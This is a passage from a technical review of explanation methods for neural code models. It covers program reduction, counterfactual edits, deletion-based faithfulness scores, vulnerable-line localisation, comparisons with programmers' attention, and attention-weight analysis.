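| Functions from GitHub projects | 54.9 → 46.2 | 61.8 → 52.4 | 69.8 → 60.8 |

One Juliet program copies 11 characters into a buffer with room for 10. The reduced version has an empty loop where the copying used to be, so nothing can overflow, but the CNN still flagged it.

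The bug survived in about 62 per cent of detections for s-bAbI, 77 per cent for Juliet and 84 to 87 per cent for GitHub (the second figure divided by the first), so the detectors with the lowest recall look the most signal-aware. This is partly because about 12 per cent of the GitHub detections could not be shrunk at all and so kept their bugs. The synthetic programs also seem to contain patterns that reveal the label. On both synthetic sets, the three networks agreed on more than 90 per cent of the detections in which the bug survived, despite their very different designs.

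Suneja and colleagues describe signal-aware recall as an upper bound, because a still smaller fragment without the bug might exist. The measure can also be too strict when a detector responds to both the overflow and a harmless pattern nearby. If the harmless pattern alone is enough to keep the prediction, the reduction may delete the overflow, and the detection then doesn't count even though the detector responded to the bug.

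### Defining features in WheaCha

A fragment can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary. *WheaCha* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) illustrates this with a method that a model correctly names `addItem`. One line of the method writes "Add item;" to a log. Given only that line, the model still predicts `addItem`, but deleting the line from the full method barely changes the model's probabilities. The expression `mItems.add()` is both sufficient and necessary. Given only that expression, the model predicts `addItem`, and without it the model predicts `retQueue`.

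WheaCha divides a program into "wheat", the defining features, and "chaff", the rest. The wheat is the smallest part that meets two conditions:

```
model(wheat)                 = model(program)
model(program without wheat) ≠ model(program)
```

The search tries each statement alone, then every pair, then larger combinations, until one meets both conditions. It then trims the expressions in those statements and replaces names with words new to the model. In more than a million programs, the first stage never needed more than three statements.

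Wang and colleagues tested two models that name Java methods, one that finds misused variables in C#, and CodeBERT, which described Java functions in English. The wheat averaged 5.7 to 9.9 tokens, depending on the model and dataset, and never exceeded 15. For a sorting method, it was the single variable name `swapped`. In 49 to 78 per cent of cases, the wheat consisted only of isolated names. CodeBERT had the lowest share, and the rest of its wheat included at least one larger expression. Two of the models also received data-flow links as input, but those links were essential in less than 3 per cent of cases.

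### Building a rationale from nothing

CodeQ works in the opposite direction, starting with no context and adding tokens. Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, use it to explain each token that a model generates. At every step, CodeQ tries all the earlier tokens and adds the one that raises the probability of the target token most:

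```
rationale ← rationale + the token j that maximises P(target | rationale + j)
```

The search stops when the model predicts the target, and the tokens collected so far are the rationale. For one generated `else`, the rationale included `if`, `self`, `=` and a line break. CodeQ then sorts the tokens into categories such as loops or punctuation and adds up the results over thousands of predictions.

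Khati and colleagues studied a Python completion model with 110 million parameters and a Java test-writing model with 400 million. For Python prompts containing a signature and part of a body, tokens from expressions appeared in rationales an average of about 117,000 times per trial, and identifiers about 69,000 times. Conditionals appeared 328 times and loops 261 times. They conclude that the model relies more on shallow syntax than on program logic.

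The counts don't establish that, because code contains far more names and brackets than loop keywords, so a model that picked tokens at random would also produce lopsided counts. The order reverses in the same results when categories are compared by the typical probability attached to their tokens, which is 0.092 for loops and 0.070 for conditionals, against 0.060 for expressions and 0.058 for punctuation.

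In a survey, 37 participants marked the tokens they thought were responsible for ten outputs. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, the overlap with CodeQ's rationales was 0.074 for Python completion and 0.306 for Java tests. However, eight of the ten outputs were wrong, and people may find it hard to say which tokens led a model to a mistake.

### Edits that change the answer

An ideal counterfactual explanation changes the input as little as possible while producing a different result, according to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In the running example, changing `>` to `<` might change the invented prediction from `max` to `min`, which would show that the prediction depends on the direction of the comparison. If renaming `best` to `lowest` throughout also changed the prediction to `min`, the model would be relying on the variable's name over what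 the code does, since the function would still return the largest item.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Dillig and colleagues, 2021) generates such edits with a masked language model, which fills in hidden tokens. The method hides one token, tries plausible replacements, and extends the most promising choices to more tokens if the prediction doesn't change. When it renames an identifier, it changes every occurrence. A good counterfactual should also change the correct answer, as the `<` edit does, but the method cannot check this, so it relies on the model being explained usually being right.

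The tests used three models at Facebook that review code changes. One model predicted that a change would slow the software down. Replacing a call to `genHandle` with `genSimple` reversed the prediction, which pointed the developer to the `genHandle` call as the likely cause.

Cito and colleagues sampled 30 code changes for a model that detects unsafe data flows, and kept the 11 whose predictions they could reverse by editing at most five tokens. These inputs had 48 to 315 tokens, and the average edit replaced between 2.3 and 5 of them. In ten of the 11 cases, at least one of the top five edits matched an expert's stated reason. Another method, which only deletes tokens, found no explanation for four of the 11. The match with experts is impressive, but it covers only about a third of the original sample.

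In a separate study of 30 predictions, three Facebook employees found 25 explanations useful and correctly judged whether the model was right in 26 cases. The study had no comparison with judgements made without explanations, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped. The participants also made use of bad explanations, taking a nonsensical edit as a sign of a false alarm.

### Can anyone trust an answer about `> best`?

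The main objection to reduction is that the fragments it produces don't resemble the training data. A naming model has to return some name even when the input is `> best`, and that name may be little evidence of how the model handled the whole function. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) found this problem in models of English text, which kept their predictions on drastically shortened inputs that people could no longer answer well. It attributed this to overconfidence and oversensitivity to small changes.

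The `addItem` case shows that the worry is justified for code, because the model's prediction for a fragment didn't carry over to a larger program containing it. The model predicted `addItem` from the log line alone. But when Wang and colleagues removed `mItems.add()` from the full method, the model predicted `retQueue`, even though the log line was still there.

Requiring valid code only partly answers the objection. The reduced Juliet program compiled, but nobody would write a function with an endless empty loop in the middle. CodeQ addresses this by training the model further on inputs with randomly missing tokens, so that inputs with gaps resemble its training data. The rationales then describe the retrained model, which may not behave like the original.

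Wang and colleagues tested the objection by adding reduced programs to the training data, with labels checked by 542 students and professional developers. They then retrained the models and searched for the wheat again. The wheat was unchanged for 93 to 97 per cent of programs, while SIVAND's fragments were unchanged for only 38 to 46 per cent, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs affect SIVAND much more. The comparison somewhat favours WheaCha, because the new training examples came from WheaCha's own search. Many also carried the original program's label, so the retraining taught the models to predict that label from such fragments.

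In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found that the border pixels of an image were enough to both train and test a classifier. Borders are familiar input to a classifier trained on them, so they must carry information about the label. Models of code may likewise learn real regularities in their datasets that have nothing to do with the task.

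A vulnerability detector that flags a harmless program has made an error, whatever the reason, and Suneja and colleagues found many such errors. These errors are weaker evidence that the detector ignored the real bug in the original program. Counterfactual edits leave most of the program in place, so they support claims about the original more directly, provided that the edited version is code someone might write.

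### Tests on larger models

The closest recent test of reduction on large language models shortens prompts instead of programs. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applied delta debugging to the worked examples in prompts for six models. On average, it removed 65 per cent of the examples' characters without changing the logical content of the output. It tended to keep identifiers, as in the older studies, but also declarations and logical expressions, and it removed most of the explanatory prose. This suggests that large models can also do without much of their input, but not that names alone are enough for them. The comparison with the older studies is limited because an example in a prompt plays a different role from a program under analysis.

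Large language models can also propose counterfactuals for their own predictions, but *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) judged these self-generated explanations unreliable on text tasks. A developer who asks a coding assistant which change would have altered its prediction should therefore test the answer by giving the assistant the edited code in a new conversation, where its earlier answer cannot influence the result.

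## Testing attributions against deletion, known vulnerable lines and human readers

Two attribution methods can give very different maps of the same prediction, and the maps alone don't show which is right. Researchers therefore test them by deleting the highlighted code to see how the model's output changes, comparing the highlights with lines that contain a known bug, or asking programmers which parts of the code matter. Deletion tests provide evidence about faithfulness, while the other two comparisons provide evidence mainly about plausibility.

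### What deletion scores measure

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output after deleting the parts that an explanation ranks highest. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else. If *f* is the output, such as the probability that a function is vulnerable, then:

```
comprehensiveness = f(input) − f(input without the top parts)
sufficiency       = f(input) − f(top parts alone)
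```

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the model relied on the deleted parts. It also has low sufficiency, a confusing name because a low score means the top-ranked parts are nearly enough by themselves to produce the prediction.

Research on detectors that take programs as graphs often uses fidelity+ and fidelity− instead. *Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines fidelity+ as the same drop as comprehensiveness and fidelity− as one minus sufficiency, so higher is better for both.

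Suppose a detector gives the function `largest` a 0.90 probability of being vulnerable. One explanation highlights line 2, which reads the first item of a list that may be empty. Another highlights line 6, which only returns the result. With invented figures, the scores are:

| Highlighted | *f* without it | *f* of it alone | Comprehensiveness, or fidelity+ | Sufficiency | Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
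| line 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| line 6 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

Deleting line 6 makes almost no difference (fidelity+ of 0.02), but its fidelity− is nearly as good as line 2's because this detector gives a high probability to almost any fragment.

The scores also depend on how the researcher deletes tokens. According to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), masking a token can give different results from replacing it, so explanations are comparable only if they use the same kind of deletion.

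Deletion tests, like reduction methods, give the model unfamiliar input. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) try to solve this problem in *Robin* by training two extra networks, called approximators. One learns to classify programs from the important features alone and the other from the remaining features, so both are trained on programs with gaps. Compared with three existing methods, Robin's explanations had 6 per cent higher fidelity on the original classifier and 67 per cent higher on the approximator. The second comparison favours Robin because it trains its explainer and approximators together. As with CodeQ's retrained model, a result for the approximator may also not hold for the original.

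Deletion tests favour methods that work by deletion. Occlusion finds the single part whose removal lowers the output most, so no other method can score higher on comprehensiveness when the test removes one part in the same way.

Another check, which Sarpong and Commey list separately, is whether the scores add up to the model's output. Methods such as integrated gradients pass it by design. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on it. In general-purpose language models, the gap between the scores' sum and the output correlated only weakly with how well the ranking did in a deletion test (−0.26) or an insertion test (−0.22), which puts the top-ranked parts back first. The ranking beat random orderings on 91 per cent of targets under deletion and 78 per cent under insertion.

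### Random explanations and changing winners

Cheng and colleagues tested ten explainers on seven vulnerability detectors, all recurrent or graph networks rather than transformers. The programs came from SARD, a widely used collection of test cases, and BigVul, a set of real C and C++ functions with published vulnerabilities. Most of the detectors had F1 scores above 0.9 on SARD but much lower scores on BigVul. (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of vulnerable functions caught, and runs from 0 to 1.) The researchers applied the explainers only to correct detections and included a baseline that picked tokens or graph nodes at random.

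Random explanations also got good fidelity− scores on the four graph detectors. For BigVul they also had low fidelity+ scores, so the detectors made the same predictions with the random nodes removed and with only those nodes left. Cheng and colleagues judged fidelity− inadequate and relied mainly on fidelity+.

For the three detectors that read code as a sequence of tokens, they altered the top-ranked tokens and measured the average drop in predicted probability. These are the results for seven tokens:

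| Explainer | TokenLSTM, SARD | TokenLSTM, BigVul | SySeVR, SARD | SySeVR, BigVul | VulDeePecker, SARD | VulDeePecker, BigVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| LRP | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Gradient × input | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| SHAP | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| DeepLift | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
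| Random | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. DeepLift works similarly but scores inputs relative to a reference input.

Every explainer beat random choice by a wide margin, so the highlighted tokens affected the detectors. LIME ranked first or tied for first in five of the six columns, perhaps partly because it builds its scores from altered inputs like those in the test. The other explainers' ranks varied across columns. For example, gradient × input came second for TokenLSTM on SARD but tied for last among the explainers for SySeVR on BigVul.

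The best graph explainer varied by detector. DeepLift had the highest fidelity+ for DeepWuKong and Reveal, while GNNExplainer, which learns which links in a graph to keep, did best for IVDetect. A ranking from one detector is therefore poor evidence for choosing an explainer for another. The size of the drop is also hard to compare across datasets, because seven tokens may be a smaller part of a real function than of a test case, and a lower starting probability limits how far it can drop.

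Roy, Roy and Roy (2026) made a similar comparison with newer models in *How Faithful Are Post-hoc Explanations for Transformer-Based Software Models?* Their method, CoScoreX, scores a token using both similar examples and examples from the opposite class. They compared it with six established explainers on four transformer models, measuring comprehensiveness and sufficiency. CoScoreX was competitive and stable across models and tasks, and did particularly well on sufficiency, finding small sets of tokens that preserved the prediction.

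High sufficiency scores are less persuasive because random explanations also did well on the equivalent measure for Cheng and colleagues' graph detectors. Roy and colleagues list the limited scope of masking-based measures and the similarity of the datasets they used among their study's limitations.

### Looking for the bug itself

Vulnerability datasets often record which lines are at fault, so researchers can check whether an explanation points to them. But it can be unclear which lines should count. In one SARD program, an early line allocates 50 bytes for `data`, and a later call to `memmove` reads 99 characters from it. The `memmove` call triggers the bug, but the fix enlarges the allocation. Since the `memmove` line is the same in the vulnerable and repaired versions, the allocation is more useful to a detector trained to tell them apart.

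Cheng and colleagues expected explainers to find the fixing lines for this reason. They measured coverage, the share of the tokens on those lines that an explanation included. For SySeVR, with seven tokens per explanation, coverage and fidelity were:

| Explainer | Fidelity, SARD | Coverage, SARD | Fidelity, BigVul | Coverage, BigVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| LRP | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
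| Gradient × input | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| DeepLift | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Random | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Highest possible | – | 0.86 | – | 0.28 |

DeepLift had the lowest fidelity of the five explainers on SARD but the highest coverage. On BigVul, no explainer was more than two percentage points above random choice. The graph explainers showed the same mismatch between fidelity and finding triggering lines. GradCAM found about 80 per cent of these lines for DeepWuKong, while DeepLift, despite its higher fidelity+, found fewer than random choice did.

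Transformers did no better in *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, a 2025 study by Pintore, Piras and colleagues, who trained three models on each of three datasets and tested them all on BigVul. One of the models, LineVul, already highlights suspicious lines for its users, based on the lines' attention weights in the first layer.

The researchers scored tokens in four ways: by the total attention weights in the first layer, by those in the last layer, with integrated gradients, and with AttnLRP, a version of LRP with added rules for attention. They summed the scores on each line and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. Their metric, Detection Alignment, divides the overlap between these scores and the labelled lines by their union. Because each line's label is either 1 or 0, the formula reduces to:

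```
alignment =              relevance on vulnerable lines
            ─────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
            number of vulnerable lines + relevance on all other lines
```

If line 2 of `largest` scores 1 and the other five lines score 1.5 between them, the alignment is 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 0.4. These were the averages on BigVul:

| Trained on | Model | F1 | Attention, first layer | Attention, last layer | AttnLRP | Integrated gradients |
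|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 0.17 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
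| PrimeVul | CodeT5 | 0.29 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.006 |

LineVul trained on PrimeVul performed too badly to include. Pintore and colleagues conclude that even accurate detectors mostly base their predictions on lines that are not vulnerable.

The metric makes the case look stronger than it is, though the claim may well be true. Alignment can be low even when the vulnerable line ranks first. In a 30-line function with one vulnerable line, alignment would be only 0.10 if that line scored 1 and the others averaged 0.3. The table also has no random baseline. The nearest thing to one is CodeT5 trained on Devign, which had the highest alignment in the table even though its F1 was only about 0.10. A detector that flagged every function would have about the same F1, because about 5 per cent of the test functions are vulnerable.

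In one function where `strcpy` could overflow a buffer, CodeBERT trained on Devign flagged the function correctly, but its first-layer attention was higher on other lines, including a call to `memcpy`. The researchers think the model may have learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerabilities, because `memcpy` appears 766 times in Devign's vulnerable functions, while `strcpy` appears in only 36 of those functions. Supporting that explanation would also require knowing how often `memcpy` appears in Devign's safe functions.

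### The detector's mistake or the explainer's?

When an explanation misses the bug, either the detector relied on something else, or the explainer failed to show what the detector relied on. A correct highlight is ambiguous too:

| | The explainer is faithful | The explainer is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **The detector used the bug** | finds the bug | may miss it |
| **The detector used something else** | misses the bug | may find it by luck |

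Deletion scores help to show whether the explainer or the detector is responsible when the chosen tokens miss the fixing lines. Deleting the tokens LIME chose for SySeVR on SARD lowered the predicted probability by 0.86, although they covered only 21 per cent of the fixing lines. The detector clearly relied on those tokens, so it probably accounts for much of the low coverage. On BigVul both the drop in probability and the coverage were low. The explainer may have failed, or the detector may have used so many clues that deleting seven tokens made little difference.

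Testing a detector without an explainer gives firmer evidence about it. Cheng and colleagues repaired some of the vulnerable functions by hand, and the detectors still flagged many of them. The detectors raised fewer false alarms on the repaired versions that came with the dataset. This difference suggests that they had learned what the dataset's patches look like rather than what makes code safe.

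Cheng and colleagues also retrained detectors on pairs of functions that differed mainly in the fixing lines. If the same explainer finds those lines more often with the retrained detector, the original detector was at least part of the reason the explainer missed them before. The explainers' sensitivity to the fixing lines varied between the old and new detectors. The researchers took this as a sign that explainers mainly pick up differences between vulnerable and safe examples, rather than how a vulnerability works.

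Detection Alignment scores a vulnerable function as zero when the detector fails to flag it, so a low average can reflect poor detection as well as poor localisation. Missed functions can't fully explain the PrimeVul results, though. CodeT5's F1 of 0.29 means that it flagged at least 17 per cent of the vulnerable functions, so its average alignment on those was at most about 0.06.

The models also take only the first 510 tokens of a function as input. About two-fifths of the vulnerable functions were longer than that, and if the bug came after the cutoff, it was missing from the input to both the detector and the explainer. The labels can also be wrong, because BigVul takes them from patches, which sometimes change unrelated code.

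Which component failed matters little to a developer looking for a bug. *UntrustVul* (2025) therefore sets faithfulness aside and tries to identify alerts whose highlighted lines are unrelated to a vulnerability. Another option is to train a model to name the vulnerable lines directly. LocVul does this by generating the lines as text and then matching them to the source. But the generated text may not appear in the program, and *X-LocVul* (2026) treats as a separate question whether mapping the answer to a real line makes it more accurate.

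### Agreement with programmers

In *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers When Generating Code?*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024) had two experienced programmers mark the important words in the descriptions of 1,138 Python tasks from HumanEval and MBPP, two standard sets of programming exercises. The programmers marked about seven words in an average description of 30. They agreed substantially with each other, scoring 0.72 to 0.73 on the main rounds of labelling, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 is perfect.

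The researchers then applied up to 12 attribution methods to GPT-4 and five open models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters. One of the methods, BERT masking, replaces each word with one predicted by the language model BERT and measures how much the generated program changes. The table shows agreement with the programmers for the top 5, 10 and 20 tokens, averaged over the five open models. F1 measures the overlap between the two selections. Alpha also measures agreement but, unlike F1, corrects for chance.

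| Method | F1, top 5 | Alpha, top 5 | F1, top 10 | Alpha, top 10 | F1, top 20 | Alpha, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT masking | 0.457 | 0.27 | 0.514 | 0.26 | 0.521 | 0.12 |
| SHAP | 0.306 | 0.11 | 0.415 | 0.18 | 0.480 | 0.16 |
| Input × gradient, while writing code | 0.383 | 0.22 | 0.479 | 0.31 | 0.492 | 0.24 |
| Last-layer attention, while writing code | 0.309 | 0.10 | 0.472 | 0.27 | 0.514 | 0.24 |
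| First-layer attention, while reading the task | 0.246 | 0.01 | 0.427 | 0.20 | 0.505 | 0.22 |

Kou and colleagues name BERT masking as the best match. It has the highest F1 throughout, but input × gradient has a higher alpha for 10 tokens, and BERT masking has the lowest alpha of all 12 methods for 20 tokens. The higher F1 scores on the right are less impressive than they look, because picking 20 of the 30 words at random would already catch about two thirds of the words that the programmers marked.

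The results depend too much on the attribution method to support the paper's conclusion, drawn from the low agreement, that language models don't reason about programming tasks as people do. GPT-4 agreed with programmers least of the six models when measured with BERT masking and five tokens, but most, by a very small margin, when measured with SHAP. Agreement also didn't rise with ability. CodeParrot solved under 4 per cent of the tasks and CodeGen solved 24 per cent, yet CodeParrot's alpha was 0.48 and CodeGen's was 0.29 for last-layer attention with 10 tokens while the models read the task.

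Kou and colleagues also examined 211 incorrect programs and judged that attention patterns could explain 57 of the errors (27 per cent). The share was 31 per cent for CodeGen and 8 per cent for GPT-4. In 32 of the 57 cases, the model seemed to overlook an important part of the task, such as the word "count". In the other 25, it gave weight to the right word but misused it. For instance, CodeGen highlighted "bell" when asked for the *n*th Bell number but wrote a factorial function. A comparison with correct programs would show whether models overlook such words just as often when they succeed.

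In a separate study, 22 students rated highlighted versions of eight tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. SHAP scored 5.13 for matching their own attention, ahead of a gradient method at 4.59 and an attention method at 3.62. On the labelled benchmark, however, the gradient method had matched programmers better than SHAP. So even when people are the standard, which method does best depends on whether they mark words in advance or judge finished highlights. Fourteen of the 22 students still said they didn't trust the model.

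Eye tracking records where people look, so researchers don't have to ask them what they consider important. *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (2024) compared SHAP scores with where programmers looked while summarising code, and found no statistically significant relationship. But how long people look at a word may not show how much it matters to them.

*Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code* (2026) describes how programmers read a Java method called `compareIds`. Neural models tend to give a lot of attention to the names of called methods, but the programmers spent little time looking at the call to `compareTo`, perhaps because they recognised it at a glance. A transformer trained on eye-tracking data correctly predicted the low attention to that word. Overall, it predicted the group's gaze about as well as an individual participant's gaze did. That makes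 it a good model of how people read code, but a map that imitates human gaze could be completely wrong about the model it is supposed to explain.

The same problem affects every comparison with people. A tool that highlighted the verbs, conditions and quantities in a prompt without running any model would probably agree well with the programmers in Kou and colleagues' study. But it would produce the same map for CodeParrot and GPT-4, and that map could hardly be faithful to both. Agreement with people therefore measures plausibility. Disagreement is informative only when other evidence, such as a deletion test, indicates that the explanation is faithful. It then shows that the model uses different clues from the ones people use.

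### When a harmless edit changes the explanation

Renaming a program's variables doesn't change what the program does, but it can change the explanation of a model's prediction even when the prediction stays the same, which a user might not expect. In an example from Li and colleagues, a network called TBCNN sorted programs by function, and an explainer listed the five most important features of a program that compares two strings. After the researchers renamed the variables, the network put the program in the same category, but only one of the five features remained on the list.

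Li and colleagues attribute unstable explanations to the explainer, which analyses each program separately and may pick up noise. Their method, Robin, therefore trains its explainer to give similar explanations for a program and its edited copies. They report that it was about 16 times as robust as three existing methods.

An explanation could also change because the model is using different evidence. Suppose the model correctly predicts the name `largest` from the variable `best`, but relies on the comparison once `best` is renamed `v1`. The prediction stays the same, but a faithful explanation has to change, and an explainer trained to stay constant would hide that change. Stability alone is also easy to achieve, since a method that always highlighted the first line would be perfectly stable. A deletion test on both versions would help show whether the model had changed its evidence.

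Edits that leave a program's behaviour intact still seem to affect models' predictions. *Learning-based Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2024) removed and added comments, inserted irrelevant code and renamed identifiers, and found that renaming affected detectors the most. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025), most models performed worse after behaviour-preserving edits to the form of conditions and loops.

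Explanations based on groups of tokens may be more stable than those based on single tokens. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) clustered tokens by their hidden states and measured how much the clusters changed after an edit to the code, on a scale where 0 means no change. Renaming identifiers gave a score of about 0.33, so the clusters before and after overlapped by about two thirds on average. The paper calls this robust and says that token-level scores, by contrast, often fluctuate under such edits.

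Larger models may also have more stable explanations, although the evidence comes from ordinary text rather than code. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) compared six models under edits such as swapping and deleting words. Edits changed the explanations of decoder models 73 per cent less often than those of encoders, and stability was 44 per cent higher in a model with 70 billion parameters than in one with 7 billion. If code models follow the same pattern, results from small encoders such as CodeBERT may overstate how unstable explanations are for today's coding assistants. But renaming a variable throughout a program can change dozens of tokens at once, so it tests stability differently from swapping a few words in a sentence.

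## Reading attention weights

Some of the attributions in those tests were attention weights, used as scores for tokens or lines. Unlike a list of scores, attention can also show which parts of a program a model relates to one another. Kou and colleagues compared attention with the words that programmers marked, but most studies of code compare it with the program's syntax or data flow, because software can extract those without human judgement.

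A transformer computes attention weights on every run, so they are cheap to collect. For each token *t*, a head's weights sum to one and set the proportions in which it mixes the value vectors:

```
update(t) = Σ_s weight(t, s) × value_s
```

### From an attention map to a graph

For a program of *n* tokens, each head produces an *n* by *n* table of weights, called an attention map. Researchers turn it into a graph and compare that with a graph of the program:

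1. Merge split tokens. If the tokeniser has cut a name into pieces, average the weights of the pieces.
2. Apply a threshold. Every weight above it becomes a link, and the rest disappear.
3. Build the program's graph. For syntax, two tokens are related if they share a parent in the AST. For data flow, the relations are the ComesFrom and ComputedFrom edges.
4. Count how many of the head's links match relations in the program's graph.

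```
precision = matching links / all of the head's links
recall    = matching links / all relations in the program's graph
F-score   = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Take line 3 of `largest`, `for x in items:`. All five tokens hang directly from the for-loop node, so each is related to the other four. That makes 20 relations, counting both directions. An invented head might give these weights:

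| Token being updated | `for` | `x` | `in` | `items` | `:` | `items` on line 1 | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `for` | – | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| `x` | 0.06 | – | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| `in` | 0.04 | 0.07 | – | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| `items` | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 | – | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| `:` | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – | 0.02 | 0.80 |

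The last column covers the token itself and 21 others, none of which gets more than 0.05. With a threshold of 0.3, four links remain and all four match, so precision is 1, but recall is only 4/20, or 0.20, and the F-score is 0.33. With a threshold of 0.05, 12 links remain and 11 match. Precision falls to 0.92, but recall rises to 0.55 and the F-score to 0.69. The one wrong link, from `items` to `items` on line 1, is missing from the syntax graph but is a ComesFrom edge in the data-flow graph.

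All four links above the higher threshold go to the next token, so a head that only linked each token to its right-hand neighbour would also get perfect precision here. The higher threshold also limits recall. Because each token's weights sum to one, at most three of them can exceed 0.3, so no head could find more than 15 of the 20 relations on this line.

Merging tokens by averaging their weights can also remove links. If the tokeniser had split `items` in two and the attention weight from `in` to each piece had been 0.25, the average would be 0.25 and the link would fall below the 0.3 threshold. Tokenisers split long names more often than keywords, so averaging is more likely to remove links to identifiers.

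### Three studies from 2022

In *What Do They Capture?*, Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022) applied this comparison to CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a similar encoder also trained on data-flow graphs. Using 5,000 code samples, they counted attention weights above 0.3 as strong links and ignored heads with fewer than 100 of them. They measured precision, the share of strong links that joined tokens with the same parent. It was 67.25 per cent in the best CodeBERT head, in layer 11 of 12, and 59 per cent in the best GraphCodeBERT head, in layer 12. They concluded that attention aligns strongly with syntax, especially in the deeper layers.

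Wan and colleagues measured how much the weight between two positions varies from program to program, to rule out heads whose links depend only on position. A head that always links to the next token has low variability. The best CodeBERT head had high variability, so its links depended on the content of the code. The 67 per cent is still hard to judge without a baseline, because tokens with the same parent are usually close together, so a head that linked nearby tokens at random would also link some of them.

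They also rebuilt syntax trees from attention, using a method that needs no threshold. It finds the two neighbouring tokens whose attention distributions differ most, cuts the program between them and repeats this on each part. Using the average attention in layer 8 of CodeBERT, the rebuilt trees scored an F1 of 45 per cent against the real ones. Trees that always branch to the right scored 26 per cent, and random trees 17 per cent. These baselines make the result better evidence that attention reflects syntax.

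Sharma and Fard (2022), in *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, studied which kinds of token receive the most attention. They trained BERT, an encoder originally built for English, from scratch on about 165,000 Java samples. Up to layer 11, identifiers received the most attention, between 30 and 45 per cent. Separators such as semicolons and brackets came next, and data types came last. The markers that BERT adds at the start of the input and between its parts received at most 10 per cent, compared with up to 60 per cent in English.

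Sharma and Fard acknowledge that identifiers and separators may receive more attention simply because they are the most common tokens in code. The model could also handle a token well while giving it little attention. Modifiers such as `public` received very little, but when the researchers hid them, the model filled the gaps with modifiers almost every time (F1 of 0.99). This was an easy test because Java has few modifiers.

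Sharma and Fard applied the finding about identifiers to detecting whether two pieces of code do the same thing. A classifier for this task usually takes the hidden state of the start marker as input. When they replaced it with a weighted sum of the identifiers' hidden states, CodeBERT's F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.76. Some of the gain may come from combining many hidden states rather than from choosing identifiers.

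Mohammadkhani, Tantithamthavorn and Hemmati (2022), in *Explaining Transformer-based Code Models*, corrected for how common each kind of token is. They added a six-layer decoder to CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, trained the models on three tasks, and measured the attention that each generated token paid to the input. They then divided each category's total by its number of tokens and rescaled the results to add up to 100. These are the figures for CodeBERT:

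| Token type | Translating Java to C# | Summarising Java | Summarising Python | Fixing Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the method | 21.4 | 39.4 | 46.2 | 22.0 |
| Input variables | 9.6 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 16.6 |
| Names of called methods | 24.3 | 10.5 | 16.0 | 20.3 |
| Local variables | 11.4 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 17.9 |
| Type names | 20.7 | 13.1 | – | 9.8 |
| Keywords | 6.5 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Everything else | 6.3 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 5.6 |

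The pattern is plausible, because a method's name often describes what the method does, which matters for a summary, while translation requires getting the types right. But these figures are per token, and whether the model "focuses on names" depends on whether one reports attention per token or in total. If we multiply the figures by the number of tokens of each type, the method's name received only about 7 per cent of all attention when CodeBERT summarised Java, while punctuation, constants and similar tokens received about 47 per cent.

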